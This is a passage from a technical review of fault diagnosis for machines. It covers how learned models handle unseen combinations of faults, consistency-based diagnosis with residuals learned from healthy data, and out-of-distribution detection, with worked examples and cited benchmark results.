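When the effects of faults add, the state with two faults is the sum of the two single-fault states minus the healthy state. The weights are 1, 1 and −1, which total 1. More generally, a combination of k faults is the sum of its k single-fault states minus k − 1 times the healthy state. For a system of 20 components that are each either healthy or faulty, the healthy state and the 20 single-fault states therefore determine all 1,048,576 states.

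Without the healthy recordings, weights that total 1 can produce only the single faults again. A recording of one pair of faults could replace the healthy recordings. The first bearing system of Xu and colleagues was trained on single faults without healthy data, so this theorem would not have covered its combinations even if the energies had been additive. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, the data do not determine combinations outside the hull.

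Ordinary training drives the probability of an unseen combination towards zero. Compositional risk minimisation avoids this by first comparing only the combinations that occur in training, learning an energy for each value of each attribute and an offset for each combination. It then calculates the offsets of the missing combinations from the training data and, by default, treats all combinations as equally likely. An engineer would want to replace that default with realistic fault rates, because otherwise the system would report rare combinations far too often.

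They tested it on six collections of images and text. In most cases, they left one combination out of training and repeated the test for each combination that could be left out. The scores below are for the group on which each classifier did worst.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Compositional risk minimisation | The same method with no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 43.0% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
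| Celebrity faces | 39.0% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Pairs of sentences | 7.5% | 58.7% | 74.7% |

On a collection with up to 360 groups, some of them already missing, the result rose only from 35.3% to 40.3%. None of the tests involved machines.

The theorem also assumes that the model is right for every possible reading, including those that almost never occur in training, and no engineer can have such a model. If the noise in the three-sensor machine is small, single faults almost never produce readings near (2, 3, 2). The training data then barely constrain the energies there, and the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

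"Additive" can also mean different things. Suppose a symptom appears in 10% of healthy machines, 82% of those with only fault 1 and 55% of those with only fault 2. For machines with both faults, the noisy-OR predicts 91%, while additive energies predict 98%. Both rules fit the single-fault data perfectly, so an engineer has to choose between them on other grounds.

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) has a theorem that does not require additivity. It assumes that the data are generated by hidden quantities that influence one another. The theorem covers a new combination if, for each hidden quantity, the values of everything that influences it stay within the range seen under some training combination. That training combination can differ from one hidden quantity to the next. In the heat pump, whether the liquid boils depends on both the pressure drop and how far the liquid is below its boiling point.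 A restriction combined with too much refrigerant makes both unusually large, which neither fault does alone, so single-fault recordings would not meet the condition.

### What ordinary networks learn

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study what a learner does with an unseen combination when nobody has built in a rule. Their theory covers kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new case and the training cases and approximate some neural networks. They assume that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many components the cases share. Such a model can memorise any training set, but for an unseen pair its output is always

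f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

The model has one value for each component and adds them. If the correct answer for a pair is not such a sum, the model cannot get every unseen pair right, however well it fits the training data.

It can go wrong even when the correct answer is a sum. In one task, each component stood for a number from −4 to 4 and the model had to add two of them. The training set contained every pair with at least one zero, much like a set of single-fault recordings. The model learned these pairs perfectly but underestimated all the others, because it had stored part of each training answer as a fact about that particular pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. For a family of such tasks in which the numbers average zero, they prove that the model multiplies the correct answer by

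m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p counts the numbers that are paired with every other number in training. S measures how strongly the model represents single components. It is 0.5 if the model represents only these, and lower if it also represents specific pairs. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model gives 4 instead of 6 for 3 + 3. Raising p to 3 increases m to 0.86. The leak also affects models that identify which components are present, which is closer to diagnosis, so an alarm threshold set on single faults could be too high for combinations.

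When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained image-recognition networks to add numbers represented by pictures, the networks' answers for unseen pairs were also too close to zero, and larger training sets reduced the error. In another task, one component determined which of two others mattered. When the training set left out so many combinations that that component alone predicted two-thirds of the answers, the networks relied on this shortcut and did worse than chance on the missing combinations. They did better than chance when fewer combinations were missing.

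A little extra data can greatly improve accuracy on unseen combinations if it resolves an ambiguity in the rule being learned. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) describes networks trained on facts about 200 artificial worlds that left the underlying rule ambiguous. The networks answered between 2.6% and 10.9% of the withheld combinations correctly, depending on the version of the task. After further training with a single added fact that resolved the ambiguity, they answered between 77.4% and 100% correctly, while networks trained for just as long without it hardly improved. For a machine whose faults might interact in only a few known ways, the equivalent would be to record the pair of faults whose predicted combined effect differs most between those possibilities.

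## Learning normal behaviour and reasoning from the deviations

Recording a well-chosen pair of faults can establish how they interact, but someone has to damage a machine to do it. Recordings of a healthy machine are easier to obtain, and a learning algorithm can use them to build the model for consistency-based diagnosis. The system learns to predict each sensor's reading from the others when the machine is healthy, and treats each failed prediction as a conflict. The search for diagnoses then works as it did for the multipliers and adders.

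### From healthy recordings to a list of suspects

Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, built a system of this kind for two simulated water tanks. Water flows into tank 1, then into tank 2, and then out. Four sensors measure each tank's level and outflow. Jung assumed that the engineers had no accurate equations and knew only the structure, meaning which quantities depend on which. For example, they knew that a tank's outflow depends on its level, but they didn't know the formula.

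The first step is to find sensors that can predict one another. Tank 1 has three known relations: the outflow depends on the level, the level sensor measures the level, and the flow sensor measures the outflow. These relations contain only two unknowns, the true level and the true outflow. Two relations are enough to work out both, which leaves the third as a check. The level reading should therefore predict the flow reading.

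Software can search larger structural models for the smallest sets of equations that outnumber their unknowns by one. The structural model of a car engine in Jung's *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) has 94 equations and 90 unknowns, too many to search comfortably by hand.

The second step is to learn the missing formulas. For the tanks, Jung chose seven sets of relations and trained a neural network for each, using only fault-free data. Some of these networks have memory, because the level in a tank depends on how much water has already flowed in.

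In use, the system subtracts each prediction from the measured value to get a residual, and raises an alarm when the residual leaves its healthy range. Noise makes every residual fluctuate, so one large value proves little. Many systems therefore use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which adds up the excess over time:

T(t) = max(T(t − 1) + |r(t)| − J, 0)

Here r is the residual and J is a threshold slightly above the usual size of r in a healthy machine. If J is 2 and the residual rises to 3, T grows by 1 with each reading until it passes the alarm limit. A brief spike raises T, but T soon falls back to zero.

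The last step is to reject every diagnosis that cannot explain the alarms. When Jung simulated a leak in tank 1, two residuals left their healthy ranges. Both relied on the water balance of tank 1 and on its flow sensor, so either an error in the balance, as a leak would cause, or a faulty flow sensor could explain both alarms. One residual also relied on the link between level and outflow, and the other on the level sensor. The hitting-set method would therefore also list a blocked outlet combined with a faulty level sensor.

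A third residual also relied on the water balance and should have reacted to the leak, but it did not change significantly. This did no harm, because consistency-based diagnosis draws no conclusion from a missing alarm. Under the exoneration assumption, the residuals without alarms would have ruled out every fault that could explain the two alarms.

In a second test, Jung simulated a blocked outlet on tank 2, and the residuals narrowed the cause down to that outlet or the tank's level sensor. The networks' training data contained no examples of either fault. However, each test contained only one fault, and Jung mentioned hitting sets as a way to handle several faults but did not try it.

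### Three thermometers on a pipe

A smaller, invented example shows how a pair of faults gets onto the list. Hot oil flows through a pipe past three thermometers, A, B and C. In healthy recordings, the oil cools by 10 degrees between A and B and by another 10 between B and C. Three regression models learn this pattern, and each gives one residual. The only faults considered are thermometer faults.

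| Residual | Affected by a fault in A? | In B? | In C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁: reading of B minus the value predicted from A | yes | yes | no |
| r₂: reading of C minus the value predicted from B | no | yes | yes |
| r₃: reading of C minus the value predicted from A | yes | no | yes |

Suppose the alarm limit is 2 degrees and the thermometers read 90, 86 and 70. Then r₁ is 6, r₂ is −6 and r₃ is 0, so the first two residuals raise alarms. The first alarm rules out a healthy system and a fault in C alone. The second rules out a fault in A alone. The two remaining minimal diagnoses are that B is faulty or that A and C are both faulty.

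The readings could mean that B is reading 6 degrees too high, or that A and C are both reading 6 degrees too low, so that their errors cancel in r₃. The second explanation requires a coincidence but is possible, and the system found it without data from any faulty thermometer.

If the readings are 90, 86 and 73 instead, r₁ is 6, r₂ is −3 and r₃ is 3. All three residuals raise alarms, and no single faulty thermometer can affect all three. At least two thermometers must therefore be faulty, but the residuals don't identify which ones.

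### Rejecting some diagnoses and ranking the rest

*Combining model-based diagnosis and data-driven anomaly classifiers for fault isolation* (Jung, Ng and colleagues, 2018) uses alarms to reject diagnoses and past fault data to rank the rest. A mechanic loses only some time if the ranking is wrong, but may never check a diagnosis that the system has wrongly rejected.

The rejection step therefore overestimates what each fault mode F can do. It assumes that F can produce any residuals in the set

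Φ(F) = W₁ × W₂ × … × Wₙ

where Wᵢ contains all real numbers if residual i is sensitive to at least one fault in F, and only the range from −Jᵢ to Jᵢ if it is not. A sensitive residual may take any value, including zero. This makes the method robust to interactions between faults. If one fault hides or halves the effect of another, an alarm may fail to appear, but the system will not reject the true combination as a result. The residuals that F should not affect must really be unaffected, however, even when all its faults are present together.

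This caution can leave a long list of possible fault modes. In the thermometer example, two alarms leave five of the eight. If the plant had 17 other possible faults that did not affect these residuals, the same alarms would leave 655,360 of 1,048,576. Listing only the minimal diagnoses cuts the list to two, but the true fault mode may include additional faults.

Ranking the remaining candidates makes the list more useful. For each fault, Jung and colleagues trained a classifier to draw a boundary around the residuals recorded when that fault was present. A candidate's rank is the share of new readings that fall inside its boundary. These boundaries usually underestimate the range of residuals a fault can produce, because the next occurrence may be larger or smaller than those on record. A candidate with a rank of zero therefore stays on the list. Readings outside every boundary count towards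 an "unknown fault".

The system was tested on sensor faults in a turbocharged car engine on a test bench. The first time each fault occurred, the system correctly ranked "unknown fault" highest. An expert then identified the fault, and the system learned from the recording. When the faults occurred a second time, the system ranked each of the three highest, at 0.99, 0.61 and 0.91. In one of these cases, the fault was smaller than before and triggered only one of the two residuals in use. The ranking still separated it from another fault, which the alarms alone could not do.

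### Ranking a pair from single-fault data

Two simultaneous faults usually produce residuals that lie outside the boundary of either fault alone, so ranking a pair would normally require recordings of that pair. Jung and colleagues avoided this by judging each fault only on residuals that the other fault does not affect. For a pair of faults 1 and 2, the rank is

rank({1, 2}) = (1/N) × the sum of C₁(k) · C₂(k) over the N readings

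C₁(k) is 1 if reading k looks like fault 1 on the residuals that fault 2 does not affect, and 0 otherwise. C₂(k) is defined the same way, with the faults swapped. A reading therefore counts only if it looks like both faults. Both classifiers can learn from single-fault recordings, because the residuals they use should look the same whether or not the other fault is present.

In the thermometer example, this is possible because a fault in A affects r₁ but not r₂, and a fault in C affects r₂ but not r₁. Single-fault recordings of A and C are therefore enough to rank the pair, even if the two errors cancel in r₃.

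Jung and colleagues tested two pairs of engine faults. One combined a faulty airflow sensor with a faulty pressure sensor in the intake manifold, which distributes air to the cylinders. The other combined the same manifold sensor fault with a faulty pressure sensor at the intercooler, which cools the air before it reaches the manifold.

| Candidate | Rank when airflow and manifold sensors were faulty | Rank when manifold and intercooler sensors were faulty |
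|---|---|---|
| Any single fault | 0 | 0.01 at most |
| Airflow and manifold sensors | 0.63 | 0 |
| Manifold and intercooler sensors | 0 | 0.55 |
| Unknown fault | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The system ranked the true pair of faults first both times, although no training recording contained two faults. This is direct evidence that a partly learned system can identify an unseen combination. The candidates also included single faults, unlike in some of the zero-shot tests. But the evidence comes from two data sets, and the researchers had built pair classifiers only for the two pairs they tested. The residuals also came from a mathematical model of the engine, so only the ranking was learned.

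Sensor faults are also a favourable case because, as Jung and Krysander point out, a designer can decouple a sensor fault by computing a residual without that sensor. A leak or a worn turbocharger changes the air flow itself, so its effect is harder to remove by choosing which sensors to use.

### Learned residuals on a real engine

The same research group at Linköping University later published data from such an engine as a public test. In *The LiU-ICE Benchmark*, Jung, Frisk and Krysander (2024) name inaccurate models and limited training data as the main complications. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) presents six teams' solutions. In 2025, Pill, Jung and colleagues revived the DX Competition, a contest for diagnosis systems, with LiU-ICE as one of its three benchmarks.

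Competitors received ten signals from the engine, the structure of a model without its parameter values, and 25 recordings. Two recordings were fault-free, and the other 23 each contained a single fault: an airflow or pressure sensor reading that was off by 5% to 20%, or a leak in the intake manifold.

*Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues) describes the winning entry. To detect faults, the system used a neural network trained to reconstruct healthy signals, and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of a fault. It raised an alarm only when at least 80% of the readings in the last seven seconds looked abnormal, then kept the alarm on until the end of the recording.

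For isolation, Coursey and colleagues used the engine's structure to choose four sets of signals and trained a network on healthy data for each. In theory, the pattern of alarms from the four resulting residuals distinguishes all four faults, but the data were too noisy and limited for this to work consistently. They therefore replaced the rejection step with a classifier trained on labelled faults. Its four probabilities add up to 100%, so it could not have reported two simultaneous faults even if the test had included them.

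| | Recordings supplied to competitors | New driving cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 87% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 52.6% |
| Average probability given to the correct fault | 73.8% | 66.2% |

The 87% is an average over time. The system eventually detected all 23 faults, but it detected the smaller leak only in the last 14% of the recording. The 73.8% comes from recordings that the classifier had trained on, so it is not a fair measure of accuracy on new data. The 66.2% is a better measure, although that test left out the leaks, which had been the hardest fault to identify. For the three sensor faults it did include, average isolation accuracy fell somewhat, from 77.6% on the training recordings to 66.2% on the new driving cycle.

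Detection did collapse on the new cycle, which represented city driving. The system reported a fault 91.3% of the time when the engine was healthy, so its detection rate of 100% means little. Even so, the entry scored 71.2%, more than ten points ahead of second place.

### When a false alarm rejects the truth

False alarms do more harm than missed alarms in consistency-based diagnosis, because a false alarm can remove the true diagnosis from the list of candidates, while a missed alarm only leaves the list longer than necessary.

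Suppose the pump in the thermometer example slows to a speed absent from the training data. The oil now has more time to cool and loses 15 degrees between thermometers instead of 10. The readings are 90, 75 and 60, and all three thermometers are correct. But r₁ and r₂ are −5 and r₃ is −10, so all three residuals raise alarms. By the earlier reasoning, the system concludes that at least two thermometers are faulty. It therefore rejects the correct diagnosis, that none is faulty, and keeps only incorrect diagnoses with two or three faults.

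Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, tried to prevent such errors by training several networks for each residual. Each network predicts both a value and the variance it expects around that value. The total uncertainty is then

average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted values

The first part represents noise. The second measures how much the networks disagree, which tends to increase when the input is unlike the training data. If they disagree too much, the system labels the residual "out of range" and draws no conclusion from it. Otherwise, it raises an alarm when the residual is more than 2.576 times the square root of the total uncertainty. For normally distributed errors, this threshold would give a false alarm in 1% of healthy readings.

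They compared this system with one that used fixed alarm limits and did not check for disagreement.

| System | Healthy readings judged faulty | Faulty readings judged possibly healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Two simulated water tanks | fell from 4.3% to 1.2% | rose from 14.2% to 16.8% |
| Exhaust treatment in a heavy truck | fell from 15.0% to 3.7% | rose from 36.5% to 50.9% |
| LiU-ICE engine | fell from 2.5% to 0.5% | rose from 34.6% to 38.4% |

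Discarding residuals when the readings fall outside their familiar range is usually a good trade, because a fault often lasts for thousands of readings and the system can miss half of them and still detect it. However, the fault itself can push the readings outside that range, and the system may then discard the residuals that would have revealed it.

The check would not help with the slower pump. The networks that predict B take only the reading of A as input, and 90 degrees at A is familiar at any pump speed, so their predictions would agree and be wrong. Adding pump speed as an input might not be enough. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that if an input had little influence during training, an unusual value of it may not make the networks' predictions differ. Pump speed would be such an input if the pump always ran at one speed in the training data.

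All the faults listed for the three systems occurred singly. The evidence that neural residuals can isolate faults therefore comes from single faults, while the successful engine test with pairs of faults used residuals derived from physics. None of these studies tested learned residuals and consistency-based rejection together on two simultaneous faults.

### When the structure is wrong

Rejecting a diagnosis also depends on knowing which faults leave each residual unaffected. A designer may derive this correctly from the structure, but the network may still react to those faults. In the two-tank test of Mohammadi and colleagues, one residual kept raising alarms when the outlet of tank 2 was partly blocked, although that fault should not have affected it. Each alarm would wrongly rule out the blockage. They explain that the network had learned statistical correlations instead of the real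 relationship between the signals.

One remedy is to train each network on a wider range of data that is normal for its own part of the machine. A recording made with a blocked outlet is faulty for the system as a whole, but healthy for a residual that does not depend on the outlet. Training that residual's network on the recording can teach it to ignore the blockage. However, this requires recordings of faults, which training on healthy data was meant to avoid.

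If nobody knows the structure, an algorithm can look for it. Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta (2021), in *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data*, propose two searches that use only healthy recordings. The thorough search takes each sensor in turn, tries to predict it from all the others, and then drops predictors one at a time until no smaller set predicts it well enough. With 20 sensors, each one has 2^19 = 524,288 possible sets of predictors, so this search can take too long. The quicker search starts with the best predictor and adds others as needed, but it finds at most one relation per sensor and may miss some that would help separate faults.

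Either search can find that two temperatures rise and fall together, but not whether a leak would disturb that relation. That information has to come from engineering knowledge or from recordings of the fault.

*Discovery of fully efficient fault indicators along a data-based diagnosis process* (Bezmaternykh, Travé-Massuyès and Chanthery, 2026) describes DT4X+, an algorithm that searches for formulas whose values are close to zero for the healthy system and some faults, and clearly different from zero for the other faults. It arranges these formulas in a decision tree, where the value of each formula determines which branch a case follows until it reaches a diagnosis. An engineer can read the formulas, unlike the weights of a neural network, and compare them with the physics of the system.

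An earlier version, DT4X, chose each formula to separate two classes and ignored the rest. A formula could therefore be zero for half the recordings of some third fault and non-zero for the other half, which made it useless for rejecting that fault. DT4X+ adds a penalty for each class that a formula splits:

4 × (share sent left) × (share sent right) × (weight of the class)

Before weighting, the penalty is 0 if the formula puts all recordings of the class on the same side and 1 if it splits them evenly. The penalty affects which formula is chosen only once a formula separates the two target classes with more than about 97% accuracy.

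Accuracy changed little. It rose from 99.71% to 99.85% on a two-tank system and from 98.97% to 99.48% on data from a steam superheater, but stayed the same or fell slightly on two simple circuits. Training on the two-tank system took nearly three hours instead of about half an hour. The main benefit is that each formula now responds consistently to nearly every class, which a residual must do to be usable for rejection.

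DT4X+ still needs labelled recordings of every class, and each branch of its tree ends in one label, so it cannot name a combination that was absent from training. An engineer could take the formulas out of the tree and use them for consistency-based diagnosis, which might find such combinations, but Bezmaternykh and colleagues do not report trying this. They would also have to show that a formula that equals zero under each of two faults alone still equals zero when both are present.

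### A learned model that does not guess

These systems raise false alarms because a network makes predictions even for conditions absent from its training data. *Safe Partial Diagnosis from Normal Observations* (Stern and Juba, 2019) describes a model that avoids this by making predictions only for inputs it was trained on. For each component of a circuit, the model records which output followed each input while the circuit was working. If the component later receives one of those inputs and gives a different output, it is "surely faulty". If the input is new, the model gives no diagnosis.

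The guarantee holds as long as a healthy component always gives the same output for the same input. Unfamiliar conditions cannot cause false alarms, because the method never flags a component as faulty based on an input it has not seen before.

Stern and Juba give an example in which components A and B feed component C. In normal operation, with both circuit inputs at 1, all three components output 0. Later, with the same circuit inputs, A outputs 1, B outputs 0 and C outputs 1. A must be faulty, because it gave a new output for a familiar input. B behaved normally. C received a 1 from A, an input absent from the observations of normal operation, so the learned model cannot determine whether C is faulty. A complete model of the circuit would show that C is faulty too, so the learned model identifies only one of the two faults in this unseen combination.

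The number of healthy observations it needs is surprisingly small. Suppose the model can observe the output of every component, and the circuit inputs follow the same probabilities in normal and abnormal operation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model will then find a faulty component in at least a share 1 − ε of abnormal cases, provided the number of healthy observations m satisfies

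m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(nV/δ)

Here n is the number of components and V is the largest number of different inputs that any component can receive. For 100 logic gates with two inputs each, and with δ and ε both set to 0.1, the formula gives 83 observations. For 1,000 gates it gives 106. The number grows slowly because the model learns each component separately, so the observations don't have to cover the possible states of the whole circuit.

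Few machines have a sensor after every component. With fewer sensors, the model can only learn the behaviour of groups of components between two measured points, and a deviation from that behaviour means that at least one component in the group is faulty. Stern and Juba tested this on a circuit with 65 components.

| Internal measuring points | Cases in which the model caught the faulty component, after 256 healthy observations | Other components in the accused group, on average |
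|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12.4 |
| 8 | 55% | 7.5 |
| 16 | 72% | 5.7 |
| 57 (all) | 100% | 0 |

Stern and Juba also injected two and three faults at once, with four measuring points. Extra faults made the model more likely to find at least one faulty group, because more outputs were wrong. Most of the classifiers trained on single faults did worse when faults were added, but finding one faulty group is much easier than naming every fault. The model can identify several faults only if they lie in groups that do not overlap. Stern and Juba leave open how many observations a complete diagnosis of multiple faults would need.

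The method works directly only where inputs repeat exactly, as they do in digital circuits. A temperature of 90.31 degrees may never occur twice, so modelling the oil pipe requires an assumption about the values between the recorded ones. Stern and Juba suggest that engineers could supply this assumption, for example by stating the general form of each component's healthy behaviour. The method's guarantee would then depend on how accurate that assumption is.

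## Recognising that a case is unfamiliar

Stern and Juba's model gives no diagnosis when a component receives an input that was absent from its training data. Similarly, a classifier that could recognise an unseen combination as new could hand the case to a person or another diagnosis system instead of naming the combination. That would answer the third claim against classifiers, that they give no warning of a new case.

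Researchers call the task of recognising unfamiliar cases out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An open-set classifier combines this with ordinary classification, naming the known faults and rejecting everything else as "unknown". Most methods calculate a score for each case and flag the case as unfamiliar when the score crosses a limit. Engineers can set the limit from familiar data alone, for instance so that 95% of familiar cases are not flagged. How many unfamiliar cases the method misses depends on the score and on the machine.

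### Ways to score a case

The simplest score is the highest class probability. If a classifier gives label c the score f_c(x) for readings x, the probability of that label is

p(c | x) = exp(f_c(x)) / the sum of exp(f_k(x)) over all labels k

The system flags a case as unfamiliar if even the most probable label has a low probability. *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features* points out that this is often unreliable, because the probabilities of the known labels must add up to 100% even when none of them is right.

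The energy score leaves out the division:

E(x) = −log(the sum of exp(f_k(x)) over all labels k)

Here a case with high energy counts as unfamiliar. Both scores can fail on the earlier two-sensor classifier, whose outputs for "healthy", "fault 1" and "fault 2" are 5, 10x and 10y.

| Readings | Actual state | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | healthy | 98.7% | −5.0 |
| (1, 0) | fault 1 | 99.3% | −10.0 |
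| (1, 1) | both faults | 49.8% | −10.7 |
| (3, 2) | both faults, more severe | 99.995% | −30.0 |

The highest probability gives a warning at (1, 1), but energy gives none at either combination. Both combinations have lower energy than any training state, so by this score they are the most familiar cases in the table. This happens because the classifier's scores keep growing with the readings, and nothing in the training data limits them.

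Distance scores measure how far a case lies from the training data. If z is the list of features that a network calculates from the readings, μ_c is the average of these features for class c, and Σ describes how much they vary, the Mahalanobis distance is

d(x) = the smallest value of √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)) over all classes c

When the features vary equally in every direction, this is the ordinary distance to the nearest class centre divided by the spread.

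One-class models ignore the labels and learn only where the training data lie. Some enclose the data in a sphere with centre a and radius R, and flag a case if ‖z − a‖² > R². Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input x and reconstructs it as x̂, and flag a case if the error ‖x − x̂‖² is large. *Machine Learning-based Intelligent Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Real-Time Validation Process* (Abboush, 2024) combined an autoencoder with clustering to detect unknown faults in cars, both single and simultaneous, and sort them into groups. A one-class model trained only on healthy data would flag known faults too, so to pick out combinations it must also learn from single-fault recordings.

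An ensemble consists of several models trained separately on the same task. Their disagreement is

H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

where H(p) = −(the sum of p(c) · log p(c) over all labels c). Suppose one model gives fault 1 a probability of 99% and another gives fault 2 a probability of 99%. The average is 50% for each fault, and the disagreement is 0.64. If both models give each fault 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero.

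Results for ensembles are mixed. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024) left some single bearing faults out of training and found that ensembles detected them better than two other kinds of uncertainty-aware network. But they cut the recordings into overlapping stretches and split these at random between training and testing, so the familiar test cases shared readings with the training data. This probably made those cases easier to recognise as familiar.

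*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) compares five signals for deciding which diagnoses to withhold when a bearing runs at a new speed. The confidence of a single simple classifier worked best, and ensemble disagreement worked worst. Even with the best signal, about 38% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, averaged over all acceptance rates.

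### Masked combinations look familiar

Suppose the features of a healthy machine centre on (0, 0), those of fault 1 on (1, 0) and those of fault 2 on (0, 1). Readings are normally distributed around each centre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. The system flags any reading more than three standard deviations (0.6) from the nearest centre.

If the faults' effects add, the combination centres on (1, 1), which is 5 spreads from the nearest centre, and the system flags it. But if fault 1 masks most of the signal from fault 2, the combination may centre on (1, 0.1). That is half a spread from the centre of fault 1, so the system accepts it as a single fault.

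| State | Distance from the nearest centre | Share of readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 alone, (1, 0) | 0 spreads | 1% |
| Both faults, no masking, (1, 1) | 5 spreads | 97% |
| Both faults, (1, 0.6) | 3 spreads | 56% |
| Both faults, (1, 0.3) | 1.5 spreads | 10% |
| Both faults, strong masking, (1, 0.1) | 0.5 spreads | 2% |

Detection therefore works worst where masking is strongest. A classifier is also most likely to miss the second fault in these cases, so the crew may get no warning when they most need one.

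Averaging many readings helps only if the scatter is random noise. The average of 100 readings would then have a spread of 0.02, and (1, 0.1) would lie 5 spreads from the nearest centre. But averaging does not remove the scatter that comes from differences between bearings, fault sizes and operating conditions, which can stay the same throughout a recording.

Zhu and colleagues also flag a case if its distance to the nearest centre is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest. This test would catch a combination at (1, 0.5), which is 2.5 spreads from fault 1 but has a ratio of 0.45. But in this example it would also flag about 30% of genuine readings of fault 1, because the classes are too spread out. They reduce this problem by training their network to make each class compact and keep the classes apart. The combination at (1, 0.1) would still pass, because its ratio is only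 0.1.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study whether a better algorithm or more data could solve the problem. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, performs as close as desired to the best rule available to it. The same algorithm must do this for every kind of unfamiliar case that the assumptions allow.

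They prove that this is impossible if there are no restrictions on the unfamiliar cases, because these may then overlap with familiar ones. For example, both fault 1 alone and the masked combination can produce readings near (1, 0.1). A classifier should accept such readings if combinations are rare and flag them if combinations are common, but it cannot learn how common they are from training data that contains no combinations.

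Even when familiar and unfamiliar readings don't overlap, a classifier cannot always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. The result applies if the rules can flag any given reading and can accept infinitely many readings as familiar. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification. But a network trained on single faults would have no general guarantee of learning where the familiar readings end, even if no single fault could produce the readings of any combination.

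A classifier can learn to recognise unfamiliar cases if the number of possible readings is finite, familiar and unfamiliar readings never overlap, and the set of rules it can learn is rich enough. Ten on-off alarms, for example, can form only 1,024 patterns. With enough recordings of the healthy machine and each single fault, the classifier will have seen nearly all the patterns that these states commonly produce, and it can flag any other pattern. It will still miss a combination that produces the same pattern as a known state.

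Fang and colleagues also show that if the familiar data can follow only a finite number of distributions and the range of possible readings is bounded, OOD detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must be nearly as good as possible both at accepting familiar cases and at flagging every kind of unfamiliar case that might occur with that distribution. For a machine, one rule would have to accept the single faults and flag all the combinations that can occur. Engineers could make such a rule more likely to exist by adding a sensor that distinguishes a masked combination from a single fault.

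*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gets more positive results by weakening the requirement. In uniform learning, one fixed number of training cases must be enough for every situation the assumptions allow. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm may keep collecting familiar data until it has enough for the situation at hand, as long as it eventually stops.

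| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar readings never overlap | impossible | impossible |
| A gap of more than τ separates them | possible | possible if familiar readings stay within a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of the two distributions has a density without abrupt changes | possible | possible under the same condition |
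| They never overlap, and familiar readings have a continuous distribution over a convex region | possible | impossible |

The rule for the second row accepts a reading only if it lies within τ of some training reading. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and false alarms become rarer as familiar data accumulate. For fault combinations, the assumption means that a second fault always moves the readings noticeably away from those of any single fault. Strong masking violates this assumption. The condition of limited size is easier to meet because every sensor has a limited range.

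A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity is a poor assumption for fault combinations. If the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the familiar region, convexity means (0.5, 0.5) must be too, but an unseen combination of mild forms of both faults could produce exactly those readings.

Non-uniform learning also makes it impossible to say in advance how many recordings the algorithm will need. This matters in practice because the "familiar" data for this task include recordings of single faults, which are expensive to collect.

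### Tests with combinations as the unfamiliar cases

Few researchers report separately how many combinations a detector missed and how many known cases it wrongly flagged. Xu, Kong and colleagues report both numbers for the first stage of their bearing system, which separates combinations from other cases.

For other experiments, the published averages still limit the possible size of the errors. Zhu and colleagues report the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for diagnosing known cases and one for rejecting combinations. If that mean is 79.7%, neither accuracy can be below 66%.

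| Experiment | Known cases flagged or misdiagnosed | Combinations missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of Xu, Kong and colleagues' system | about 4% flagged | about 4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, best of eight tasks | at most 2.3% | at most 2.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, worst of eight tasks | at most 34% | at most 34% |

Zhu and colleagues tested six competing methods, which scored between 53.3% and 98.3%. All the methods did worst on a task in which the only change from training was an increase in the force on the bearing from 400 to 1,000 newtons. By contrast, *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* defines open-set diagnosis as having the same operating modes in training and testing, which makes it easier to attribute errors to the new faults.

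Zhu and colleagues' results may also be slightly optimistic. They chose the ratio limit of 0.3 after comparing several limits on three of the eight test tasks. Lower limits rejected too many known cases, and limits above 0.4 let through too many fault combinations. A workshop without recordings of combinations could not make that comparison.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Open-Set Recognition Methods for Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, trained several methods on an outer-ring fault and a fault in the cage, which holds the balls apart. The unfamiliar case was a bearing with both inner-ring and outer-ring damage. Three methods that use distances to class centres made no errors on known or unknown cases. An ordinary convolutional network averaged 74.3% across the two. OpenMax, which gives some probability to an "unknown" label based on the usual range of each class's features,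 averaged 78.6%.

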